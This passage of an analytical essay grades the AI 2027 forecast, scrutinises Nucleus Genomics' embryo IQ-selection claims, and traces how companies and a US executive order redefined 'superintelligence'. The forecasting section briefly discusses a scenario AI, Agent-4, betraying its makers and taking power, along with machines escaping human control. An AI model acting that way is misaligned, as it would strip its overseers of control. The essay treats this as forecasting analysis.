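This list is useful to a legislator, who could require more openness without first deciding who is right about 2027. But it leaves out the main dispute, over how likely strong AGI is to come soon. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they found it hard to identify a middle ground between the two views because a world in which AI research suddenly accelerates differs in kind from one in which it doesn't.

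### How the predictions have fared

Kokotajlo and Lifland have twice graded their own scenario. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. In the summer, the team estimated progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted speed. The table gives some individual results from both assessments.

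| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score at fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the leader, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 7 months |
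| China merges its AI research into one national effort | begins mid-2026 | no sign of it by summer 2026 |
| Leading company secure against top criminal hackers | by mid-2026 | probably not |

These are good results for such specific predictions, especially those in the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation". AI 2027 described AI agents that were impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and already changing how programmers worked, and 2025 went much like that. The authors also expected no repeat of the most alarming chatbot outbursts of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but the authors list this as only a possible counterexample because users had provoked some of it. Their largest numerical error was to overestimate how much the public would care about AI.

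The rise from 65 per cent to 70–90 per cent partly reflects a change in which predictions were counted. Between the two assessments the team dropped some predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses. The score also depends on the averaging method. In February the team averaged by category, but a simple average of all fifteen predictions would have given 75 per cent. The choice of baseline affects the score too. METR's task lengths were growing at 66 per cent of the speed shown on the graph that titotal criticised, but at 104 per cent of the speed in a typical run of the actual model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

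The rest of the story depends on how much AI speeds up the people who build AI, which is also the least certain measurement. In the scenario, AI nearly doubles the speed of progress on training methods by the end of 2026. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. A later METR study found a speed-up of 4 to 20 per cent, which METR thought too low because the programmers who relied most on AI were less willing to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their coding about four times as fast. Kokotajlo's guess that summer was a doubling of speed. If Anthropic's staff are right, the acceleration in the story may have begun, but the 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust what programmers say about their own speed.

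As of December 2026, the scenario's superhuman coder is due in three months. The team calculated in the summer that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75 per cent of the scenario's speed. They always said that their predictions up to the end of 2026 were much better grounded than the later ones, because the earlier ones mostly extend existing trends. Revenue and benchmark scores can't show whether a machine like Agent-4 would betray its makers, or how quickly it could take power if it did. Lifland and Kokotajlo warned in February that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with much confidence whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

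## Embryo selection and the promise of more intelligent children

*AI 2027* estimated when machines might escape human control. Around the same time, a few people on LessWrong proposed making humans more intelligent. They reasoned that nobody alive seemed able to work out how to control a superintelligence, so parents should have children who could. By late 2026, a New York company was using the same biology to sell parents predictions of their embryos' IQs, and headlines in English and Spanish mentioned a difference of 14 points. A couple with plenty of embryos could reasonably expect a much smaller gain, probably between two and seven points.

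In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. Embryo selection means testing them and choosing which one to place in the womb. It leaves the DNA unchanged, unlike embryo editing, which makes changes that can pass to later generations. American companies already sell embryo selection, but every developed country prohibits or tightly restricts editing embryos that will become children.

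### Cleverer people as a defence against AI

Bostrom discussed embryo selection in *Superintelligence*. In 2014 he and the researcher Carl Shulman calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 IQ points, assuming much better genetic predictions than were available at the time.

Chase Denecke, a software developer who writes on LessWrong as GeneSmith, was one of Bostrom's readers. In May 2023 he published a guide to having "polygenically screened children", and the next month he asked people to say "epilogenics" instead of "eugenics". That December, in *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, he and Ben Korpan proposed editing the genes of living adults. According to Mother Jones (2026), they argued that everyone's life depended on whether "a few hundred engineers and mathematicians" could control the machines that others were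 building. Editing adults would avoid the twenty-year wait for children to grow up.

By February 2025 Denecke had turned to writing about embryos. *How to Make Superbabies* became his most popular essay, and he used "superbabies" again in the title of a guide in April 2026. Another member of the forum had told him that the word made children sound like a product, and he had considered going back to "polygenically screened". He kept "superbabies" because his friends used the word and he thought more people would understand it.

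The 2025 essay calls superbabies a "backup plan" in case nobody learns to control advanced AI. Denecke admitted that the plan would probably come too late, because he thought it more likely than not that AI would take over the world before the first superbabies grew up. He expected gene editing to matter in perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of possible futures, mostly ones in which a war or a disaster delayed AI. He still thought it worth trying, because the research would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than AI companies were spending.

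An embryo created in 2026 would turn twenty in about 2047, so the plan is useless if the *AI 2027* forecasters are even roughly right. It makes more sense to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who, Mother Jones reports, puts the chance of AI turning on humanity by 2050 at only about 20 per cent. Benson-Tilsen is a mathematician who spent seven years at MIRI trying to make AI safe and concluded that he wasn't clever enough to do it, and that probably nobody was. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which has no connection with the university, to argue for editing embryos and to discuss how to do it safely.

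Some LessWrong readers objected to the goal itself. One pointed out that people often mistreat animals they consider less intelligent, and that a new kind of human might treat the rest of us the same way. This is close to the usual argument for fearing superintelligent machines. Others replied that the new people would be a small minority who could marry and have children with everyone else. The same objector complained that readers were deferring to Yudkowsky, who had pushed for genetic enhancement without explaining his reasons in much detail. Another obvious risk is that cleverer people would build AI faster, since the people building it now are already clever.

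### The companies and their investors

Denecke's essay was partly an appeal for money. He and Korpan had founded a company, Bootstrap Bio, which was about to ask investors for $8 million. Its early backers included Malcolm and Simone Collins, well-known campaigners for higher birth rates. By spring 2026 it had closed for lack of funding despite the attention it had attracted, although research in the sociology of expectations suggests that attention can bring in money.

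Investors preferred companies that talked about disease. Preventive started in 2025 with $30 million from backers including Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Sam Altman, and Altman's husband. Manhattan Genomics, which Cathy Tie launched the same year, has not disclosed its investors. Tie told the American broadcaster NPR that the company would "draw the line at disease prevention". By September 2026 she was running Origin Genomics, also in New York. In *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, Stein (2026) describes Origin as trying to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. The company was still testing its method on cells.

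Critics suspect that embryo-editing companies are using disease prevention as a respectable excuse for enhancement. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Mother Jones that the embryo editors' "sole purpose is 'baby improvement.'" Some of the investors have given him reason to think so. Armstrong has imagined a clinic that makes thousands of eggs from a customer's skin or blood, tests the embryos, edits the favourite and grows it in an artificial womb. He called this the "Gattaca stack", after a film about a society that discriminates against people without engineered genes. Altman wrote in 2017 that genetic enhancement and superhuman AI were both "going to happen". But what investors hope for may not be what a company's scientists are working on, and repairing one faulty gene would not by itself bring anyone much closer to raising IQ.

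The critics' numbers also need checking. Mother Jones cites a market research firm's claim that investors put $36.5 billion into genetic optimisation start-ups in 2024. That would be more than investors put into generative AI in 2023, and over a thousand times what Preventive raised. The figure probably covers a much wider market. Repeating it makes the industry look far more powerful than it is, which is Vinsel's objection to critical hype.

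### He Jiankui and the distance to 500 edits

Only one scientist is known to have edited embryos that became children. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose CCR5 gene he had altered with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. HIV uses the protein from this gene to enter cells, and he said he had made the twins immune. Nobody has independently confirmed this. His data showed that neither girl had exactly the mutation that naturally protects some people, and that one still had an unaltered copy of the gene. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. He returned to embryo research after his release in 2022 and says he wants only to prevent disease.

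*How to Make Superbabies* mentions that He Jiankui's work led to three births and that the children were healthy six years later. This is mildly reassuring about their health, but it is very weak evidence about editing for intelligence. He changed one well-understood gene, whereas thousands of genetic variants influence IQ, nearly all of them very slightly. Denecke and Korpan estimated that 500 edits would add about 50 points, or a tenth of a point each. By Denecke's own account, He's method allows perhaps five edits before the embryo has grown too much, and the record in stem cells was about ten.

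He therefore proposed editing stem cells in repeated rounds, checking the results each time, and then turning the cells into an embryo. He hoped to use super-SOX, a protein that the biologist Sergiy Velychko had engineered. It had made mouse stem cells much better at growing into healthy adult mice. Velychko needed $4 million to try the method in monkeys, and a year after publication Denecke had raised only about $100,000 for him.

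It is also uncertain whether 500 edits would do what the essay predicts. Denecke cited farm animals as evidence that breeders can push traits far beyond their natural range. Modern chickens are so much heavier than their wild ancestors that a similar change in people would make them 14 feet tall. But breeders worked over many generations and could discard the failures. Modern meat chickens are also unhealthy, as Denecke acknowledged, though he blamed this on breeders who care mainly about productivity.

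A LessWrong reader with statistical training made more specific objections. Almost everyone in the data has an IQ between 70 and 130, so nobody knows whether the small effects keep adding up far outside that range. Some variants may also be linked to IQ without raising it in the person who carries them. For example, a variant might make parents more attentive, so their children don't sleep in mouldy bedrooms and therefore do better on tests. Editing that variant into an embryo would not make the child cleverer.

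Denecke took such criticism seriously and corrected the essay in March 2025. He and Korpan had misread how a study reported its results, and fixing this cut the predicted gain in life expectancy to a third of the original figure. They also found two mistakes that had inflated the IQ estimate, and Denecke wished they had consulted more geneticists before publishing. But they now assumed a more accurate predictor as well, so the IQ estimate still rose from 50 points to about 85. An average child with 85 extra points would score higher than any existing test could confirm, and if IQ followed a normal curve all the way up, only about sixty people alive would score as high.

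### How a polygenic score works

Selecting embryos is a much more modest idea than editing them, and its promises are easier to check. Companies compare embryos using polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. For each variant, they measure how much higher or lower its carriers score on average, and they use these differences as weights. To score an embryo, a company reads its DNA and adds up the weights of the variants it carries.

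Tests for single-gene diseases are reliable. Doctors have long been able to look for the mutation in the HBB gene that causes sickle cell disease, for example. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, explains that start-ups are extending this kind of testing to traits that depend on many genes. Customers may easily assume that the new tests are equally reliable, because the same clinic takes the same few cells from the embryo, but a polygenic result shows only a change in the odds.

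A score can also seem better than it is if researchers test it on the wrong people. The historian Emily Merchant told UC Davis that the latest score for educational attainment accounts for about 15 per cent of the differences among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5 per cent among siblings. Much of this gap arises because families that share certain variants may also share money, neighbourhoods and schools. These advantages don't help a couple choose between embryos that would all grow up in the same home, so only the figure for siblings matters to them. Merchant also reported that the score predicts almost nothing for people of colour. Researchers developed it mainly from people of European descent, and its weights don't carry over well to others.

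### Working out the gain

The expected gain in IQ points from choosing the highest-scoring embryo, compared with an average one, is roughly

E × r × 15/√2.

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, which means that about two thirds of people score within 15 points of 100. r is the correlation between the score and IQ, which is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Predictions from a weak score all fall close to the average, so multiplying 15 by r gives their spread. Dividing by √2 accounts for embryos from the same parents differing less than unrelated people do. E is how many standard deviations above average the best of a group usually is, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

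With five embryos and a correlation of 0.2, the gain is 1.16 × 0.2 × 15/√2, or about 2.5 points. A 2019 article in *Cell* reached the same figure for five embryos, according to Mother Jones. The *Cell* article also found that, in large families with grown-up children, the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain in intelligence. *How to Make Superbabies*, which assumes a better polygenic score, estimates a gain of about 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos, but only 10.5 from a hundred and 12 from five hundred. Denecke wanted to edit embryos because of these diminishing returns.

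By the same arithmetic, selection could contribute little to controlling AI. Suppose parents choose 10,000 embryos and each choice adds a full 7 IQ points. If the children would otherwise have been average as a group, selection would raise the number with an IQ above 145 from about 14 to roughly 50. Nearly 5,000 such children are born in the United States every year without selection.

### "Have your best baby"

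Kian Sadeghi, who founded Nucleus Genomics at 20, traces the idea for the company to a cousin who died in her sleep at 15, probably from an undetected heart disorder, and to a university lecture on the falling price of reading DNA. He left university and raised $3.5 million in a round led by Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of Peter Thiel, who had also been the largest donor to Yudkowsky's institute. His company and the essayists share some investors and much of the same science, but Sadeghi did not get the idea from LessWrong, and his advertising is not about saving the world from AI.

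In June 2025 Nucleus launched a $5,999 service that compares embryos for disease risk and for traits such as intelligence, height and left-handedness. Advertisements in the New York subway read "Have your best baby" and directed passengers to PickYourBaby.com. *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) criticizes Nucleus and other firms for promoting "elective IVF", meaning IVF for people who don't medically need it. A couple already having IVF pays only for the test, but others must also pay for fertility treatment, and the woman must go through weeks of injections and an operation to collect her eggs.

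Nucleus also began to describe its product as AI. In October 2025 it opened an "AI genomics research arm", according to Axios' *Startup to use AI to assess disease risk in embryos* (2025). The geneticist Sasha Gusev dismissed this kind of description. In The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, he explains that researchers get the weights from a very large number of ordinary statistical regressions, with "very little AI involved". He suspected that Nucleus downloaded public weights, added them up and displayed the result on an attractive website. Nucleus has since announced its own models, which it says use machine learning, but the method still relies on adding up small effects.

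The company presented those models, called Vitruvian, in September 2026. Its technical document estimated an average difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) points out that this is not the gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo. Without a test, parents would on average get an average embryo, and the lowest of ten is usually about as far below average as the highest is above it, so the gain is about half the difference. Nucleus estimates the gain at 7.2 points.

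The arithmetic is correct. The company says its model explained about 19 per cent of the variation in intelligence within families, a correlation of about 0.44. The formula gives 1.54 × 0.44 × 15/√2, or 7.2 points. The table shows how an estimate of 2.5 points in 2019 became 14.3 in 2026.

| Comparison | IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of five embryos over the average, 2019 estimate | 2.5 |
| Best of five over the average, Nucleus's model | 5.4 |
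| Best of ten over the average, Nucleus's model | 7.2 |
| Best of ten over the worst of ten, Nucleus's model | 14.3 |

Only the increase from 2.5 to 5.4 comes from a better score. The rest comes from assuming more embryos and then making a different comparison.

The press repeated the larger number, 14 IQ points. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, used a headline about a gap "between your embryos", which is accurate but easy to misread. InfoVaticana, a Spanish Catholic news site, went further in the headline of *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026), reporting that the company's AI chooses the child with 14 more IQ points. The company's document had not claimed that, although the company could have put the 7.2 first to avoid the misunderstanding.

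### Why the real gain is probably smaller

Even 7.2 points is an average for couples with ten usable embryos, and many couples have far fewer. Some embryos fail to implant or are miscarried, so parents may end up with their second or third choice. In *Embryo selection*, the writer Gwern Branwen estimated that using the best score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would add about 3 points. When he included the losses seen in two groups of IVF patients, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Today's scores are better, but patients still lose embryos in the same ways.

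Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Testing siblings was the right method because it removes most of the advantages that families share. But the database's intelligence test is short and unreliable. According to Denecke's essay, people's results on their first and second attempts correlate at about 0.61, compared with 0.9 for a good IQ test. Researchers can estimate how well a genetic score would predict results on a more reliable test, and in a study of 4,642 pairs of siblings this correction raised one score's estimated effect by 28 per cent. The correction is legitimate if the short test measures the same ability as a full one, only less precisely, but the corrected figure is too high if the short test measures something narrower.

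Individual results would also vary widely around the average. If the model explains 19 per cent of the differences between siblings, the remaining 81 per cent comes from other genes, upbringing and chance. Assuming that scores and IQs follow normal curves, the highest-scoring of ten embryos would turn out to be the cleverest about one time in four, compared with one time in ten if the parents picked at random. About three times in ten, a sibling chosen at random would grow up cleverer than the selected one.

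### Eugenics or a bad prediction

Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies* reports that the American psychologist Eric Turkheimer, who studies the genetics of behaviour, calls Nucleus and its rival Orchid "new eugenics companies". Sadeghi answered that "best" means using science to reduce disease risk, and added that interested parents could also predict something like height. His answer is an example of a promoter describing enhancement as treatment. The description fits part of his service, but it doesn't explain why the company predicts IQ.

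Supporters usually reply that twentieth-century eugenics was coercive, whereas nobody forces parents to test embryos. The difference is important, but not everyone in the business avoids the older ideas. In his 2018 paper "Defending Eugenics", Jonathan Anomaly, a philosopher who now speaks for the embryo-testing company Herasight, worried that successful women were having too few children, with "bad effects on the gene pool". Anyone who opposes ranking people by the quality of their genes can reasonably object to that argument, even if every parent chooses freely.

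Calling embryo selection eugenics doesn't show whether it works, and some fears about it make sense only if it works very well. Fear of a hereditary class of geniuses is reasonable if selection adds 50 IQ points, but not if it adds three. Other harms can happen even if the predictions are poor. The science behind American eugenics was poor, yet state governments used it to justify sterilising more than 60,000 people. Parents who rely on a score that barely predicts intelligence could still feel that they had bought a clever child, and later be disappointed in their child.

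Sophie von Stumm, a psychologist at the University of York, objected on technical grounds, telling Mother Jones that the companies were selling "a very minimal gain" and that selecting embryos to get clever children was "pretty impossible" for now. Her first remark fits the 2019 estimate well. The second is too strong if Nucleus's results hold up, because a gain of several points would be modest but real. Urnov went further, saying that calculating a polygenic score for schizophrenia was "near impossible" and that any company promising otherwise was lying. Researchers do calculate such scores, and people with high ones develop schizophrenia more often. He would have been right to say that the scores can't be used to predict whether a particular child will develop it.

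A Nucleus spokeswoman replied that the science had "advanced significantly", especially for IQ, and that no genetic model determines a child's life. The improvement from 2.5 to 5.4 points supports her first point, if the company's figures are sound. Her second point is also true, but a slogan like "Have your best baby" hardly conveys it. Anomaly said more frankly that looking at an embryo's predicted IQ by itself was "borderline nonsense", and that parents should consider serious diseases first.

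Selecting against disease can offer parents more than selecting for intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives the example of type 2 diabetes, which about 30 per cent of people develop. The company Genomic Prediction claimed that choosing the lowest-risk embryo of five would reduce the risk to 20 per cent, which many parents would value more than a few IQ points. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* argues that the technology is ready but that the quality of predictions differs greatly between companies. Herasight sells these predictions and says its own are the best on the market, so customers should want independent comparisons. Still, critics who treat all the companies as equally bad give them no reason to improve.

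Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* makes both kinds of criticism, calling genetic optimisation "more hype than science" and Nucleus's marketing tone-deaf. Fixing the tone would be easier than answering the scientific criticism, which would require evidence. A reviewer asked Nucleus for such evidence in 2026.

### What the reviewers decided

On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims about its IVF+ service. It found that the company's evidence did not show that Nucleus could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. It also questioned advertisements that implied Nucleus could reliably predict height, eye colour, hair colour and some disease risks. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad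 claims* (2026) reports that Nucleus will appeal. No decision on the appeal was public by early December.

The division compared what the advertisements implied with what the evidence supported, which is a good way to test for hype. It did not need to decide whether embryo selection was eugenics or whether Sadeghi was sincere. Its conclusion also fits Nucleus's own figures, since a method that finds the cleverest of ten embryos about one time in four can't accurately identify it. The finding doesn't mean the score is worthless. An advertisement that described a small average gain and a large chance of disappointment might have passed, though it would have sold fewer tests. If a company refuses to comply, the division can't force it to, but it can refer the company to federal regulators.

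In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic embryo screening lacked enough evidence of benefit and safety for clinics to offer it to patients. It also said that selecting embryos for traits such as intelligence and height was outside the scope of reproductive medicine. Better data could change the first conclusion but not the second, which is about the purpose of the field. InfoVaticana reports that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has also warned that companies are moving ahead without proof.

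Neither the advertising recommendation nor the doctors' opinion has stopped sales. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (December 2026) reported that Nucleus offered to screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and still predicted intelligence. Direct evidence on whether selection raises IQ is years away. The first child known to come from a polygenically screened embryo was born in 2020, and her parents were choosing for health. Nobody can measure the adult IQ of such children before the late 2030s, and even then researchers would need hundreds of them to detect a gain of a few points. Until then, the best test is to check how well a score predicts differences between adult siblings, as Nucleus did. Independent scientists could repeat this test now if the companies gave them the weights used to calculate the scores.

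## How companies and governments took up the word "superintelligence"

People broadly agree on what an IQ point is, so anyone could check Nucleus's claim about 14 IQ points. "Superintelligence" also had a fairly stable meaning for years. Bostrom used it for a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and most people who used the word had read him or argued with him. Companies and then the US government adopted the word between 2023 and 2026, and by the end of that period its meaning had become broad enough to include a spam filter.

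### From a danger to a company name

OpenAI at first kept Bostrom's meaning. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. OpenAI said it preferred "superintelligence" to "AGI" because the word meant something much more capable. It said superintelligence might arrive within the decade and might even cause human extinction. The word made OpenAI look like a responsible company that was working on the problem early. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

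The next month Sutskever and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence. They promised "one goal and one product", a safe version of the machine Bostrom had described. The name gave them a reason to sell nothing in the meantime, which they said would protect them from commercial pressure. By April 2025 investors valued the company at $32 billion, though it had no product. That November Sutskever compared a superintelligence to a brilliant fifteen-year-old who still had to learn each job. This may be a more realistic goal, but such a machine would not be better than people at a job until it had learned it.

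Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reorganised its AI work in June 2025 as Meta Superintelligence Labs. He hired Alexandr Wang to lead it after Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Wang's company, Scale AI. A month later Zuckerberg wrote in an essay, "Personal Superintelligence", that superintelligence was "in sight". He promised everybody a personal superintelligence that would help them reach their goals and be better friends, probably through glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears.

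Zuckerberg did not define "superintelligence", and the vagueness was useful to Meta. The word suggested to the researchers Meta was trying to hire that they would work on the most ambitious project in the field, and it gave investors a reason for the spending. The word "personal" distinguished Meta from rivals who, he wrote, wanted to automate all valuable work and leave people living on a dole. Meta's shares rose 11 per cent the next day, but the essay probably had little to do with that, because the company had also just reported a 22 per cent rise in revenue, nearly all of it from advertising.

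By late 2026 Wang was using the word in its older sense. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes him warning that people could hardly keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

Microsoft defined its version more carefully. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". A few days earlier, a renegotiated contract with OpenAI had given Microsoft the right to pursue AGI on its own. Suleyman wanted systems that work on particular problems within set limits, and he rejected a machine that acts freely and can do everything. His main example was medicine. That June, Microsoft had reported that one of its systems correctly diagnosed about 85 per cent of a set of difficult published cases, compared with 20 per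 cent for a group of doctors. The doctors could not consult books or colleagues, which favoured the system, but other researchers could repeat the comparison.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes a program that excels only at diagnosis, just as it excludes a chess program. Microsoft used the word to place itself in the same race as Meta and OpenAI, and added "humanist" to reassure customers that it wasn't building the dangerous kind.

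### The call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a thirty-word statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The preamble defined superintelligence much as Bostrom had. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

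A demanding definition suited this group because it kept existing tools out of the ban. People who agreed on little else could oppose a machine that outperforms everyone at almost everything and still want AI that helps doctors. The preamble also supported its case by noting that many of the companies openly aimed to build such a machine. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed neither this statement nor the earlier pause letter.

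A rule based on the definition would be hard to enforce, because nobody can tell before training a model whether it will outperform all humans. A regulator would have to restrict something measurable, such as computing power, and would probably block some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Scientists would also want to experiment on something close to a superintelligence before agreeing that one was safe, and the statement did not specify how much of this research it would allow.

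### The order of 29 September 2026

By 23 September 2026, President Donald Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence". *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described this that day as a rebranding that used "an existing term of art". On 29 September, about two weeks after calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms wherever the order applies, according to text quoted in *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026). Trump called people who kept using them "the enemy".

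As Giella quotes it, the order justifies the new name by the abilities of "today's frontier systems", which it says do far more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. But it defines Super Intelligence as everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so the name also covers much simpler systems. The definition in 15 U.S.C. § 9401 includes any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" to meet objectives people have set. A spam filter meets that definition because it predicts whether a message is junk.

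The table shows which systems would count as a superintelligence under three of these definitions.

| System | Bostrom and the October 2025 statement | Microsoft's "humanist" version | US executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | No | Yes |
| Program that beats doctors at diagnosis and does nothing else | No | Yes | Yes |
| Machine that outperforms everyone at nearly everything and acts freely | Yes | No | Yes |

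Lawyers quickly told their clients that little had changed. The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording and that federal law still covers the same technologies. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey thought the practical difficulty would be managing two vocabularies. A company might receive a federal notice about "SI" and have to work out whether it applied to a program that its own contracts and state law call "AI".

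The order may matter more later. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump had given his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition. The deadline was 28 November, but only Congress can put a new definition into law. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said in early December that Congress would use "SI" only for a model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

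Federal agencies have mostly complied with the order, but some still use "AI". Giella found a State Department page that called an economic security programme its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times further down. Six of twelve research projects that the Department of Energy announced had "AI" in their names. These uses don't violate the order, which sets no deadline for the switch.

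Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that technology executives attended a White House summit on the day of the order and signed a separate accord. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President Vance praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those promises would be just as useful if the accord had said "AI". The new word let the administration announce a new era and gave the companies an official description of their current products that their own researchers would not have used.

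The broad definition also makes the older argument harder to follow. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, a term that covers spam filters under the federal government's definition. There is no evidence that the White House intended this confusion, but people who want to ban the kind of machine Bostrom described now have to explain the word first, and federal agencies have no separate name for such a machine if somebody builds one. Trump came close to the older meaning on 4 December, when he told reporters that the technology was super and that "sometimes it might be too super."

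### Whether the ambiguity is strategic

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, the philosophers Travis LaCroix and Fintan Mallory and the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni offer one explanation of how such words work. A word is polysemous if it has several related meanings. Polysemy becomes strategic when a speaker benefits from an audience hearing the grander meaning and can retreat to a narrow technical one if challenged. They call this "glosslighting". It can happen without any intention to deceive, because incentives can reward the use of an ambiguous word even when everyone who uses it is sincere.

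They support this by examining particular terms. For instance, a 2022 paper on "chain of thought", a method in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title said that the method "elicits reasoning". They also point out that John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract money for a summer workshop. Trump's order therefore replaced one promotional name with another.

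"Superintelligence" is not among the main terms they discuss, and it fits their account only in part. Its technical meaning is extravagant, whereas that of "reasoning" is modest, and Meta and Microsoft used the word's prestige to promote products that fall short of that meaning. The executive order fits better because it has a grand name and a modest legal definition to fall back on. However, the order states that definition openly, so a reader who checks it will not be deceived for long.

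The account is also difficult to refute, because nearly every technical word has an everyday meaning that somebody usually gains from. Close reading can show that a word can be read in a grander sense, but not that anyone believes it. An experiment could test whether people do by giving some a federal notice about "SI" and others the same notice about "AI", then asking both groups what the system can do.

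### Whether the promise can be checked

Belsunces Gonçalves puts more weight on vagueness about the future than on double meanings. He draws on statements and documents by AGI's promoters to describe "deep hype", the promise of a transformed civilisation at no fixed date. He sorts the uncertainties he finds into those about the technology itself, such as what it is and when it will arrive, and those about its consequences, from the economy to human survival. He argues that promoters manage these uncertainties with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that people don't recognise as fiction because they come from scientists and engineers.

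Safe Superintelligence closely fits the theory. In 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, though it had no product and had set no date for delivering what it promised. The theory works less well for Meta, which funds its laboratory largely from advertising profits rather than the venture capital he blames. Microsoft's larger vision is vague, but others can test its claim about diagnosis. His paper also doesn't compare AGI with equally vague promises that failed to attract money, so it can't show how much of the investment was due to the vagueness.

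He wrote that AGI lacked both a clear definition and "technical feasibility". His complaint about the definition is still fair, as the table of definitions shows. His complaint about feasibility is less convincing now, because AI systems do work that he could reasonably have called speculative when he wrote.

### What executives have written

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) worked more systematically, labelling individual sentences in 14 texts that leading AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. He was looking for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best solution to social problems. For example, "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind" would get one label for treating technology as the driver of progress and another for promising a utopia.

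He then calculated two scores for each text. Adherence is the number of points in favour of the doctrine minus the number against, and balance is the smaller number as a percentage of the larger. A text with 40 points for and 10 against has an adherence of 30 and a balance of 25 per cent, so it is fairly one-sided. A text with 40 for and 38 against has an adherence of only 2, but its balance is 95 per cent because it makes nearly as many points against the doctrine as for it. A text with 2 points for and none against would also have an adherence of 2, but its balance would be zero.

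The executives varied widely. After ChatGPT's release, their texts became more favourable to the doctrine overall, but also differed more from one another. Pérez-Urbina also found that the executives often acknowledged a risk only to present more technology as the answer. The name "Safe Superintelligence" and the term "humanist superintelligence" both follow this pattern.

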